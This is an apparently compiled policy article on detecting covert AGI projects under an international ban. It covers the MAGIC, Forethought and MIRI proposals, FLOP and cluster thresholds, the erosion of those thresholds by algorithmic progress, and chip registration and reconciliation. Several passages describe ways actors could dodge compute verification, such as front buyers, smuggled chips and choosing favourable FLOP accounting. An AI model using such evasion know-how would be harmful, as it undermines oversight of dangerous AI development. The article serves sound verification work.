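# Enforcing a Ban on AGI Research Outside an International Project: How Covert AI Development Could Be Detected

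## What the ban would cover and who might break it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most or all of the intellectual work people do, at least as well as they do. Several researchers have proposed that only one organisation, the international project, should be allowed to build AGI, and that the governments jointly running it should stop everyone else from trying. A covert project is an effort by a state, company or other group to develop AGI despite the ban and hide the work from the authorities enforcing it. The ban does little good unless the authorities can find a covert project before it succeeds.

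One argument for a monopoly is that developers who race each other have a reason to cut corners on safety, and none can slow down without handing the lead to another. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) argue that testing a finished model comes too late, because the model may pick up dangerous abilities during training, so overseers must be present throughout and able to stop the process. They think this requires one facility and a moratorium everywhere else. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note from the research organisation Forethought, emphasises the chance to pause. It argues that progress could become very fast once AI systems do much of the work of improving AI, and that even pauses of a few months would be very valuable. On either argument, a second developer working in secret would undo the benefit.

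### Three designs

Under MAGIC, a single high-security facility would be the only place where anyone could lawfully train the most advanced models. Everyone else could still build narrow systems, such as software that reads medical scans or flags fraud, and general models below a limit on computing power. Member states would order cloud-computing companies to block training runs above that limit, and would check on one another's compliance. Hausenloy and colleagues give little detail on how these checks would work. They mention hardware inspections, a directory of chips and export controls, but say they do not address political feasibility or the rules a government would need to enforce the ban.

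Two follow-up papers that autumn go a bit further. *Taking control* (2023) makes preventing others from illegally developing advanced AI part of the consortium's job, and *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) supplies draft legal text, which few people had attempted until then. Andrea Miotti, one of MAGIC's three authors, who now runs the campaign group ControlAI, has since moved to a harder position, calling in *Persuasion* in June 2026 for an outright international prohibition on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and arguing that no technical solution in sight would keep humans in charge of it.

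Forethought's plan, "Intelsat for AGI", is named after the international organisation that set up the first global satellite communications network. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which matter to chip-making. Other countries, including China, could buy in. The United States would hold 52% of the votes, enough to decide most questions alone. The project would hire one or more existing AI companies to do the work.

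The plan's summary and its draft treaty differ on what is forbidden. In the summary, members ban all frontier training runs (runs near the largest scale of the day) outside the project. The draft treaty lets a member train a very large model if the project approves and overseers can verify that the model is not becoming seriously able to automate AI research, which is closer to a licensing system than to a ban. The reasoning appears in a companion note, which Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) summarises. The idea is to restrict only the most dangerous capabilities, above all skill at AI research, and to allow helpful ones such as forecasting, though the note leaves open whether this is technically possible. Countries outside the project would count as "in good standing", and receive benefits, if it could be verified that they had not trained models above the limit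 without permission. Forethought leaves open how anyone would verify that, and describes the whole note as work in progress.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit whose researchers think superintelligence could wipe out humanity, wants no project to be permitted for now. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes a coalition led by the United States and China that would forbid large training runs, supervise medium-sized ones and leave small ones alone. The coalition would also ban research that makes general AI more capable or efficient, or that weakens the monitoring. People could keep using existing models. The halt might last decades. One suggested condition for lifting it is the creation of a globally monitored development project, so MIRI's plan could eventually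 lead to something like MAGIC.

MIRI's design has by far the most detailed plan of the three for catching cheats. It covers locating existing chips, tracking new ones as they leave the factory, checking what the chips are used for and keeping track of the relevant researchers. Scher and colleagues judged in November 2025 that the plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately, but warned that advances in AI could make it inadequate.

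*AI 2040: Plan A*, a July 2026 scenario from the AI Futures Project, recommends a verified deal between the United States and China under which many companies, rather than one project, develop AI slowly and in public view. The AI Futures Project has also published numerical estimates of how many chips a covert project could hide and how far it could get with them.

### Where governments stand in December 2026

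No government has publicly endorsed these plans or any other ban on AGI development outside a single project. The United States and China are discussing much smaller steps. In September 2026 they agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for AI incidents, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. In Shenzhen on 19 November, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI and discussed superintelligence without going into a definition, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Just before the meeting, Washington had tightened its limits on chip exports to China. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in The Straits Times, thinks an arms control treaty for AI is very unlikely any time soon.

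Other governments have asked for more than this, though not for a ban. By November, 32 states and the European Commission had signed a call from Finland and Norway for control of the most advanced models, according to Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*. The call asks UN members to explore an institution that could set standards and enable verification, but its organisers chose not to ask for a slowdown or a pause, according to InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026). Neither the United States nor China was among the original signatories, and at the UN that same week, Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI, as Aguirre (2026) notes in *Statement*. In Britain, more than 70 members of the Commons and the Lords want a law against building superintelligence, but the government does not support the bill, as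 Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*.

### What goes into building advanced AI

Developers need chips, algorithms, data and skilled people. The chips are specialised processors, mostly designed by the American company Nvidia. The Taiwanese firm TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced ones, using lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds. Miotti stresses in Persuasion that the data centres that train and run powerful models are highly visible, since they draw power on the scale of small cities. Algorithms are the methods and code that turn computing power into ability, and data is the material the model learns from. Both are information, so a thief can copy them without removing the originals. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people in the world have the skills to contribute to frontier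 research.

A model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, and the biggest systems have trillions of them. A training run starts with weights that are more or less random. Thousands of chips then process the training data, often for weeks or months, adjusting the weights until the model performs well. Engineers measure the size of the run in FLOP (single arithmetic operations), and proposals for a ban usually set their limits in the same unit. The finished weights are a file, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model or train it further. A covert project that steals a good model can therefore skip much of the expensive training.

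Chips are the part of AI development that a ban can most easily control. Hausenloy and colleagues note that chips are physical and easy to detect, and that every approach to AI needs computing power. They also acknowledge that better algorithms achieve the same ability with less computing. Scher and colleagues estimate that the computing needed has historically fallen by about a factor of three a year, which is why their agreement restricts research as well as chips. A ban that covered only big data centres would have to extend to smaller ones each year to stay equally strict.

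Verification means gathering evidence about whether the parties are keeping to the rules. Enforcement means making a violator stop, by anything from a court order to sanctions. Plan A would separate the two. Rodriguez and Cox explain that national governments would still regulate companies, while verification would be open to every country in the deal. The distinction matters most when a state breaks the rules openly. Detection is meant for violations that are hidden, so Scher and colleagues leave open ones to export controls, diplomatic pressure and harsher measures.

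### Four possible violators

A member government has the most means of hiding a project. It can put a data centre on a military base, classify the paperwork, order a company to help and keep quiet, and use its own intelligence service to watch the inspectors. Its police can help it hide the project from the other members and from whatever international body carries out inspections. One commenter in the online discussion of the AI Futures Project's scenario said the US and Chinese governments could probably build covert projects with more computing power and knowledge than outsiders have. Scher and colleagues doubt that large secret state-run AI facilities exist yet, but they think this may change as governments grasp what is at stake. They also expect the US and China each to assume that the other is hiding chips. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* says the plan aims for a deal worth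 having for each side even if it expects the other to cheat as much as it can.

Even a great power has trouble hiding its past chip purchases and its building sites, because chip companies keep customer records, often in another country, and satellites photograph construction. Miotti mentions in Persuasion that the Federation of American Scientists, a research group, mapped the growth of a large AI data centre in the United Arab Emirates from freely available images. A government that plans ahead can reduce both problems, for instance by setting chips aside before any agreement starts, which is one reason it is important to count existing chips.

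A company inside a member state is in a weaker position, because it has to fool its own government, which can demand its accounts, question its staff and search its buildings. Its employees can also resign and talk. But the company has a legitimate business, and it may already own thousands of chips and employ the right researchers, in which case it needs no secret site. It can try to pass off a forbidden training run as ordinary work in a declared data centre, meaning one that it has reported to the monitoring authority. Hausenloy and colleagues rely here on cloud providers, which already track the size of training runs for business reasons. That helps with a provider's customers but does little about a company that owns its data centres and keeps its own logs. If the government finds out and does nothing, the company becomes a front for a state, and the other members have to catch it without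 help from the local police.

A non-member state is hard to police partly because it has promised nothing. It may not bother to hide its work. If it does, it has to hide from foreign intelligence services and customs officers, but no inspector has a right to visit. It is most vulnerable when buying chips, because the companies that design and make the best ones are mostly in countries that these plans count on as members, so it has to disguise its purchases. Forethought's design would give it another reason for secrecy, since a country that secretly trained a large model could still claim to be in good standing and collect the benefits.

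Estimates that Scher and colleagues made in late 2025 suggest that a ban must account for non-members from the start. They estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

A non-state group, such as a terrorist organisation or a loose network of programmers, has to hide from everyone, including the government of the country it works in. For now, it would struggle to gather enough computing power for a state-of-the-art model. Hausenloy and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate by the researcher Lennart Heim that fewer than 100 actors in the world, probably about 30, could do so. Such groups become a serious concern if advanced AI takes fewer resources to build. Miotti warns in Persuasion that better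 algorithms and more efficient hardware could eventually put superintelligence within their reach. A group that obtained a stolen model would immediately need fewer resources.

### What a permitted project adds to the problem

The international project would probably own the largest lawful collection of AI chips in the world. Forethought wants it to fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. At that scale, even a small share of the project's computing capacity would be a large amount to lose track of. If a hypothetical project had two million chips and its managers could not account for 1% of the chips' working time, the missing capacity would equal 20,000 chips running around the clock.

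Forethought worries more that the United States, which would host half the computing power, might seize the whole project. It proposes giving the leaders of every founding member access to kill switches for the data centres. If the technology allows, the project would also encrypt the model weights and divide them among the founders, so that nobody could use them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. These are sensible precautions against an open seizure, but they do much less to prevent a slow leak of people and ideas.

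Hausenloy and colleagues propose that the project's staff face background checks, "lifestyle monitoring", secrecy agreements backed by prison, and clauses that bar scientists from similar work after they leave. They cite the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme to build an atomic bomb, as an encouraging precedent. By their account, it kept its nature secret from 1942 to 1946, with about 130,000 people working on it at its peak. But if a government could keep that many people quiet, a covert AI project with a few hundred researchers might stay secret too. Under Forethought's plan, the staff would work for private AI companies under contract, and those companies would have other customers and products. A clause against joining a competitor would not help much there, because the employer itself would have a motive to compete.

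Ideas may be harder to keep from leaking. MAGIC's researchers would look for safer designs, and one approach would be to get the same ability out of smaller models. Hausenloy and colleagues warn that if such a technique leaked, somebody could apply it to the largest models and make them much more capable. MAGIC's safety work would therefore produce some of the knowledge that a covert project needs most. Hausenloy and colleagues want MAGIC to vet its research before sharing it, even with member countries. The AI Futures Project would instead make all AI research public, which would remove the need to steal it but also let a covert project read it.

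A permitted project has some advantages for the people trying to detect violations. It would compete for the researchers a covert project wants to hire, and members who share in the results have less reason to cheat. It would also keep advancing. Rodriguez and Cox report a claim that under Plan A a covert project running on smuggled chips could not keep pace with the open ones, and a well-funded international project might stay ahead in the same way. Under a halt, the frontier would not advance, so even a slow covert project would gain on it every month. This makes it more dangerous to miss a violation under a halt, although violations are also easier to recognise.

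Violations are easier to recognise under MIRI's rules because nobody has a lawful reason to train a very large model. Data centres would still provide some cover, since they would keep running existing models and doing approved medium-sized training. A permitted project would also give an innocent explanation for huge chip orders, new power lines and job offers to well-known researchers. How much cover it adds depends on its design. In the strictest form of MAGIC there is one building, and a frontier training run anywhere else is a violation. Hausenloy and colleagues also consider a network of fewer than ten laboratories and a "compute bank" that outsiders could use remotely, and either would make it less clear which runs are violations. Forethought's project would spread its data centres over several countries and approve some large runs outside them. Under that plan, an inspector who found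 a frontier training run would have to find out who had approved it and whether the model was learning to do AI research, and could not determine the second from electricity use.

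## Writing a prohibition that inspectors can check

An inspector can count chips, read an electricity meter and go through a company's records, but none of this shows whether the company is doing AGI research. The term AGI describes what a finished system can do, so inspectors can't test for it before the system exists. Until then, the chips, code and staff may look much the same whether a company is working towards AGI or towards a slightly better chatbot.

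Even with a finished system to examine, inspectors might not be able to settle whether it is AGI. Forethought's draft treaty defines AGI as a system that can do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than people at any level of expertise. Under that definition, cheaper electricity could in principle turn a system into AGI with no change to its software. If necessary, an expert committee would decide when someone had reached the threshold. Other people use the word for much weaker systems. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a paper on how to judge claims about AGI, describes a 2023 dispute over whether an early frontier model showed "sparks" of general intelligence. Researchers largely agreed about what the model did, but not about whether it counted. Two governments could easily have the same argument over an alleged violation.

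MIRI's draft treaty prohibits superintelligence, which it defines as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can safely test for that ability, so Scher and colleagues propose that if someone develops AI beyond the treaty's limits without authorisation, the other parties will assume that the aim was superintelligence. Inspectors would only have to prove that a developer broke a limit, and the developer could not escape by claiming a different aim.

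The limits also have to apply before training ends, because a model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a few. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that the weights of the largest open models take up only about a terabyte, and that nobody knows how to prove to another government that every copy is gone.

### What a rule could measure

Proposals replace the term "AGI research" with one or more of four criteria: the amount of computation used in training, the size of a chip cluster, the results of capability tests, and the developer's declared purpose.

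Training FLOP has the advantage that a developer can estimate it in advance, and an inspector can compare the estimate with the number of chips and the hours they run. Training FLOP is also a rough guide to how capable the model will be. Scher and colleagues would rather limit capability directly, but they say nobody can confidently predict a new model's abilities before training it. A FLOP limit misses a developer who gets more ability out of less computing. It also depends on honest figures, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the EU, the United States and Britain have all relied on developers' own numbers, with no independent technical means of checking them.

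Cluster size is easier to check, since an inspector can count chips in one visit and an intelligence service may spot a large site without visiting. A cap on the size of unregistered clusters also limits how quickly anyone can accumulate FLOP in secret. But the cap covers chips that are idle or used for weather forecasting as well as those training a forbidden model, and it can miss many small clusters working together.

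Capability tests come closest to measuring what people are worried about. They could detect a small model that is unusually good at AI research, which a FLOP limit would let through. But the testers need a model to test, and Barnett warns that benchmarks (standard sets of tasks) often miss important abilities and are hard to convert into a level of risk.

A prohibition based on purpose would let the law exempt useful work such as cancer screening, but enforcing it would rely heavily on what developers choose to disclose. A covert project would not declare its purpose or hand over a model for testing. Tests and declarations can therefore help police known developers, but the search for unknown ones has to start with the chips or with people who know about them.

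### MIRI's thresholds

MIRI's draft combines limits on training with a limit on clusters. Developers would need no permission for training runs below 10²² FLOP. They would have to report larger runs in advance and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and they could not train a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. The technical body that runs the system could make exceptions, including to the 10²⁴ FLOP limit, for areas such as self-driving cars and medicine.

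A lower ceiling of 10²³ FLOP applies to further training of models that existed when the treaty began. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Developers have published the weights of many of them, so a government cannot stop people from using those models, but it can try to stop large modifications.

These limits are far below current practice. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* puts today's leading models at roughly 10²⁷ FLOP, which is a thousand times MIRI's ceiling.

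The cluster limit is 16 H100-equivalents (H100e), the computing capacity of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Anything larger is a covered chip cluster and must be in a declared facility under monitoring. Chips count towards the same cluster if they are in the same place, if the connections between their machines add up to more than 25 gigabits per second, or if someone has networked them to work on a job together. Three standard eight-chip servers in one building would exceed the limit. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains that 25 gigabits per second is slower than the links between AI machines in a data centre but faster than almost any internet connection elsewhere. In April 2026, MIRI added a limit on memory to make it harder to spread training over many small clusters.

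The largest cluster that can go unregistered, 16 H100 chips, could pass the reporting threshold of 10²² FLOP within weeks but would need years to reach the ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP for a new model. The treaty rates an H100 at 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so 16 of them deliver up to about 1.58 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second. Chips spend part of any training run waiting for data or for one another. If they achieve 40% of their maximum, the cluster reaches 10²² FLOP in about 18 days and 10²⁴ in about five years. Scher and colleagues get 7.3 days and two years because they assume 50% and use 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes twice as fast. The treaty still counts each operation on these shorter numbers in full.

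The ceiling on further training offers much less protection. By the same arithmetic, 16 H100s would reach 10²³ FLOP in about six months, or in 73 days on Scher and colleagues' assumptions. Someone with a legal, unregistered cluster could break the ceiling within a year, starting from a model already trained with far more than 10²⁴ FLOP.

Other proposals set different compute limits. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the limits in four of them. Al Ramiah and colleagues would ban runs above 10²⁵ FLOP. *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues) and *Keep the Future Human* (Anthony Aguirre) would require a licence from 10²⁵ and ban runs only at 10²⁷. Existing laws are milder. California, New York and Illinois impose safety and transparency duties above 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*, while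 the EU's threshold for extra duties is 10²⁵.

The table gives an illustrative estimate of how many H100s a developer would need to reach each threshold in three months, again assuming the chips run at 40% of their maximum speed.

| Training run | H100s needed for three months | Rules that start at this size |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | 3 | MIRI: report and get approval |
| 10²³ FLOP | 32 | MIRI: ban on further training of older models |
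| 10²⁴ FLOP | 320 | MIRI: ban on new models |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 3,200 | EU: extra duties; Miotti and Aguirre: licence; Al Ramiah: ban |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 32,000 | California, New York, Illinois: safety and transparency duties |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 320,000 | Forethought: approval by the international project; Miotti and Aguirre: ban |

### Restricting only dangerous purposes

Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* proposes a limited monopoly for the international project, so that others can still train useful large models. The monopoly would cover only training runs that exceed a FLOP threshold and aim at AI that can meaningfully automate machine-learning research or chip design, or produce other potentially catastrophic technologies such as engineered pathogens.

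Forethought suggests two ways of doing this. Companies could apply for a permit to exceed the threshold, and would get one if they were trustworthy, accepted oversight and agreed not to pursue the forbidden abilities. Or there could be no permits, and making a forbidden model would be a crime. Forethought considers the permit system more restrictive but less risky.

Purpose is harder to verify than size because it leaves little physical evidence. A forbidden model may differ from a permitted one in its training data or in how the developer scores its answers. Some of the most valuable commercial abilities also overlap with the forbidden ones. A company that trains a model to write and debug software for paying customers is teaching it much of what a machine-learning engineer does, and may honestly describe its purpose as selling software.

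Forethought proposes intense oversight of a small number of companies. The international project could test models' abilities at regular intervals during training and place its own supervisors inside the companies. A company that broke the rule might lose the right to train models, or its managers might go to prison. Forethought compares the rule to the law on financial fraud, which works even though nobody can list in advance every act that counts as fraud. One reader replied that it would be hard to draw a clear line around AI that can do AI research, and asked whether anyone had tried.

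The comparison with fraud is only partly reassuring, because prosecutors usually bring fraud cases once there are victims and records, which may be too late with a dangerous model. Forethought itself worries that a third party could give a permitted model prohibited abilities with a little extra training. The scheme seems workable for a handful of known companies that want to stay in business. It would do little to expose a hidden project, and it would give a dishonest company more lawful large training runs among which to hide a prohibited one.

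### How better algorithms erode a threshold

A FLOP limit stays fixed while researchers find ways to do more with each operation. Scher and Thiergart (2025) calculate in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that, assuming efficiency triples each year, a job that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have needed only about 1,000 two years later.

Newer estimates are mostly higher. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published in February 2026 by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gets its figure by picking a level of ability, finding the models that reached it with the least computing, and measuring how fast that minimum fell. It then takes a weighted average over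 many such levels, though the data are thin. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) made similar direct comparisons, got results from twofold to 400-fold with a median around tenfold, and called the method quite unreliable.

The disagreement greatly affects how long a compute limit would work. Suppose a government wants to stop anyone from matching a model that takes 10²⁷ FLOP today, and sets its limit at 10²⁴ FLOP. With threefold improvement each year, a developer could match that model within the limit after a little over six years. With tenfold improvement it would take three years, and with sixtyfold improvement about 20 months.

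Such calculations may overstate how much algorithmic progress helps small training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that much of the measured progress came from a few innovations that help large runs more than small ones. In one comparison, the transformer (the design behind modern language models) needed 6.3 times less computing than an older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP, but 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶. If this pattern is general, a ban on large runs would slow the erosion of its own compute limit, because developers would no longer reach the scales where the biggest savings appear. Epoch AI takes the argument seriously but notes that the paper extrapolated to 10²³ FLOP from experiments that stopped at 10¹⁸.

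Epoch AI thinks better training data explain much of the rest, including data generated by other models. In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities using 3% of the computing. This is a problem for an international project that sells access to its models, as Forethought's would, because any customer could collect their answers and train on them, and better models would give more useful answers.

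Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. An unexpected discovery of that size could make a threshold obsolete before anyone had time to lower it.

### Reinforcement learning and heavy use

Counting FLOP was fairly simple when almost all the computing went into one long initial training run. Developers now add large amounts of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. Much of this computing goes into running the model, as a company does when it serves customers.

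MIRI's definition of a training run covers any process that optimises the weights, so it includes reinforcement learning. It does not specify whether the operations used to generate the attempts the model learns from also count. If generating attempts took nine-tenths of the computing, leaving it out would reduce the total tenfold and could bring a prohibited run under the limit. The same question arises when one model generates training data for another. Negotiators would have to settle both points in a technical annex, because a developer near the limit would choose the counting method that gave the lower number.

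A finished model often does better if it is given more computing to reason at length, or to try a problem many times and pick the best answer. *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests that an ability that would otherwise require 10²⁶ FLOP of training may need only 10²⁴ if the developer uses enough computing to run the model. None of the existing laws it reviews imposes a duty based on the computing used to run a model.

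*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) proposes a score that is a weighted sum of two logarithms, one of the computing used to train a model and the other of the computing used to run it. With equal weights, a hundredfold increase in the computing used to run the model would offset a hundredfold cut in training. The paper calls this measure imperfect. It would also be hard to enforce, because a developer can run the model for longer at any time after the inspector has approved the training.

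Barnett argues that if a model is dangerous only when it runs on a very large scale, its owner will need a large cluster, which monitors should already be watching. This helps only if monitors measure clusters properly. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Running agents depends heavily on memory and the connections between chips, so a limit set in H100e, which counts only operations per second, will increasingly understate what a cluster can do with a finished model.

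### Too loose or too intrusive

Setting the thresholds lower would create more places to inspect. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100e. For sites above 0.1 megawatts, or about 100 H100e, the estimate is 10,000 to 30,000. These figures cover only buildings that people recognise as data centres. A hidden 0.1-megawatt site would be among millions of commercial customers that use similar amounts of electricity. Scher and colleagues think clusters of 10,000 chips are probably fairly easy to find, are unsure about 1,000, and expect serious difficulty below 100. They admit that their limit of 16 will be challenging to enforce.

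Lower limits also affect more people who have nothing to do with AGI. Few individuals own 16 H100s, but a university department, a start-up or a hospital that runs its own models might. According to Scher and Thiergart, the price of a given amount of computing has been falling by a factor of about 1.3 a year. If that continued, a cluster that cost $500,000 in 2025 would cost about $135,000 five years later, and many more organisations would own one. MIRI's treaty would slow the fall by banning research into better AI chips. Scher and colleagues expect that without restrictions on research, ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous, and they doubt that anyone could monitor those and think it would be wrong to try.

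Critics can therefore object that any line will be too intrusive or too loose, and possibly both. David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, objects to a safety bill that would treat models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP as frontier systems. In a post quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he says it "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". That bill would impose safety rules, whereas MIRI proposes an outright ban at a tenth of that threshold. Either limit could also prove too loose, because a few years of better algorithms could let a training run below it produce today's most powerful abilities.

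*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) makes the standard argument that most risks increase gradually while a legal threshold is a sharp line, so every threshold is a compromise between what regulators care about and what they can measure. Arms control has involved the same compromise. The 1963 test ban left out underground nuclear tests because they were hard to detect. In 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union capped underground tests at 150 kilotons, which left less room for argument than a ban on "large" tests would have.

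MIRI's treaty does allow for something between banning a training run and ignoring it, since developers could still do supervised work between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and the technical body could grant exemptions. It deals less convincingly with the problem of a fixed limit becoming too loose. A nuclear test just under 150 kilotons was about as powerful in 1990 as in 1974, but a training run just under 10²⁴ FLOP may produce a much more capable model each year, so the limit has to keep falling. The head of the technical body could lower it immediately in an emergency, but only for thirty days. After that, the United States and China would both have to agree to the new limit, and either might refuse if it would prohibit work that country wanted to continue.

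## Counting the chips that already exist

A limit on unregistered clusters is only useful if somebody knows where the chips are, so the first practical task is to register the AI chips that companies have already sold, with their owners and locations. Scher and colleagues divide this task into two parts in an appendix of MIRI's agreement. Each government has to find the clusters on its own territory, including any that owners have not reported. Every other government then needs some assurance that it has not missed or hidden any. The second part is harder because the officials who hold the records may be hiding clusters themselves.

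### Building the register

To start the register, anyone with a cluster above 16 H100e would have to declare it to the national authorities, who would share the list with the international inspectors. To find undeclared clusters, the authorities would compare the declarations with several years of sales records from chip companies such as Nvidia, AMD and Huawei, and from firms such as Dell and Supermicro that build the chips into servers.

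A few years of records should be enough, because most of the world's AI chips are new. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, an earlier work by members of the AI Futures Project, projects that world AI computing capacity will grow 2.25-fold a year. At that rate, if no chips wore out, about 56% of the capacity would be less than a year old and 91% less than three years old.

Sales records are also one of the few ways to check on a government. Scher and colleagues argue that even a classified programme probably bought its chips through traceable channels at some point. They suggest that foreign inspectors check samples of the sales data rather than all of it. Sampling works better when more of the records are false. Suppose inspectors visit the chips behind each record they pick, and a visit always exposes a false record. If 1% of the records are false, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including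 at least one. If only 0.1% are false, the chance falls to 26%, and inspectors would need about 3,000 records for a 95% chance. A single false record could cover thousands of chips, so it makes sense to check the largest orders most often.

The main weakness of a sales record is that it may name only the first buyer. American rules already require exporters to trace the end users of their chips, but enforcement gaps remain among resellers and distributors, according to the *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) from C4ADS, a non-profit that investigates illicit networks. C4ADS gives the example of a Chinese university that has also supplied a ship-design institute owned by a state defence manufacturer. An invoice to such a university would not show who was using the chips.

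The buyer may also be a front. *Chinese AI Will Match America's* (Heim, 2025) describes how Huawei used a proxy company to get TSMC to make about three million dies, the pieces of silicon that contain a chip's circuits. Heim estimates their combined computing power as equal to that of roughly a million H100s. An auditor who compared TSMC's output with its customer list would have found no gap, since TSMC had a customer for every die.

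Chip records may soon improve. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* describes an American rule of 16 November 2026 that requires a licence to ship advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Exporters can ship without a licence if the buyer is headquartered in the United States, but they must then report the shipments every month. Data centres abroad also face questions about who rents their chips. According to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, it is unclear whether the Commerce Department will enforce any of this.

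Inspectors eventually have to count the chips in person instead of relying on paperwork. Scher and colleagues note that a large data centre is unmistakable from the inside, so an inspector who enters can quickly confirm or dismiss a suspicion. Under their plan, officials would go to the major data centres on the first day, mostly to stop anyone from removing chips before the count.

Sites with more than 10,000 H100e could usually stay where they are, with monitoring equipment added. The owners of clusters below 1,000 H100e would have to move their chips into a manageable number of secure buildings, and international inspectors would accompany all major transfers. The plan does not specify what happens to clusters between those sizes. Owners would keep their chips and could still use them for permitted work. Moving the chips is disruptive, but it makes every later count much easier.

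Scher and colleagues suggest that governments persuade reluctant owners by buying their chips outright or offering cheap electricity at the monitored sites. Governments would also buy broken chips at a reduced price and certify their destruction, so that nobody could repair them and use them elsewhere. Money will do little to attract people who bought smuggled chips, because declaring the chips means admitting to a crime. A short amnesty would deal with that, but it would let some smugglers go unpunished. If some owners still hold out, the police could pose as buyers or sellers of unregistered chips.

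Scher and colleagues also consider a software update that would make existing chips report their location. They expect it to be of little use against a government, because today's chips do not have this feature, owners can decline the update, and a capable state could probably defeat it. It might still help find small owners who install the update for the security fixes included in it.

### The timetable

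The plan deals with the largest clusters first, and its deadlines roughly match the time a cluster of each size would need to exceed the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP on training new models. For illustration, the last column of the table extends the calculation to the lower limit of 10²³ FLOP on further training of existing models, which a cluster would reach in a tenth of the time.

| Cluster size | Deadline for registration | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²³ FLOP |
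|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100e | Day 1 | 1.2 days | 3 hours |
| 1,000 H100e | Day 10 | 12 days | 1.2 days |
| 100 H100e | Day 100 | 117 days | 12 days |
| 16 H100e | Year 2 | 2 years | 73 days |

The timetable would work fairly well against someone who starts training a new model on the day the agreement begins. It would work much less well against someone who wants to improve a powerful model they already have, because a cluster of any size in the table could pass the lower ceiling well before its deadline.

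Even the first deadline is ambitious. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that hundreds of data centres or more are large enough to hold 10,000 H100e, and officials would have to reach all those with AI chips at roughly the same time. This is why Scher and colleagues want governments to be tracking every domestic cluster above 1,000 H100e before the agreement takes effect.

They expect to register most of the chips quickly, even though most of the clusters would take longer, because a few huge sites hold most of the world's capacity. They show this with a curve made by fitting a standard statistical distribution to data from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a survey of more than 500 systems. The survey relies on public information and covers an estimated 10–20% of the total. It also leaves out any system that, when it started up, had less than 1% of the performance of the world's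 leading system. The leading systems now have more than 100,000 chips, so a new cluster of a few hundred would be left out. The survey is reasonable evidence that big sites dominate, but it provides little evidence about how many small clusters exist, and the authorities would have the most trouble finding those.

### When the numbers do not match

Inspectors can reconcile the records by subtracting the chips they can account for from the number sold. Suppose companies have sold a million AI chips into a country. Inspectors count 930,000. Owners hand in 25,000 broken ones, and another country's register confirms that 20,000 more arrived there after a resale. That leaves 25,000 chips, or 2.5%, unexplained. Nuclear inspectors do the same calculation with uranium and plutonium and call the remainder "material unaccounted for".

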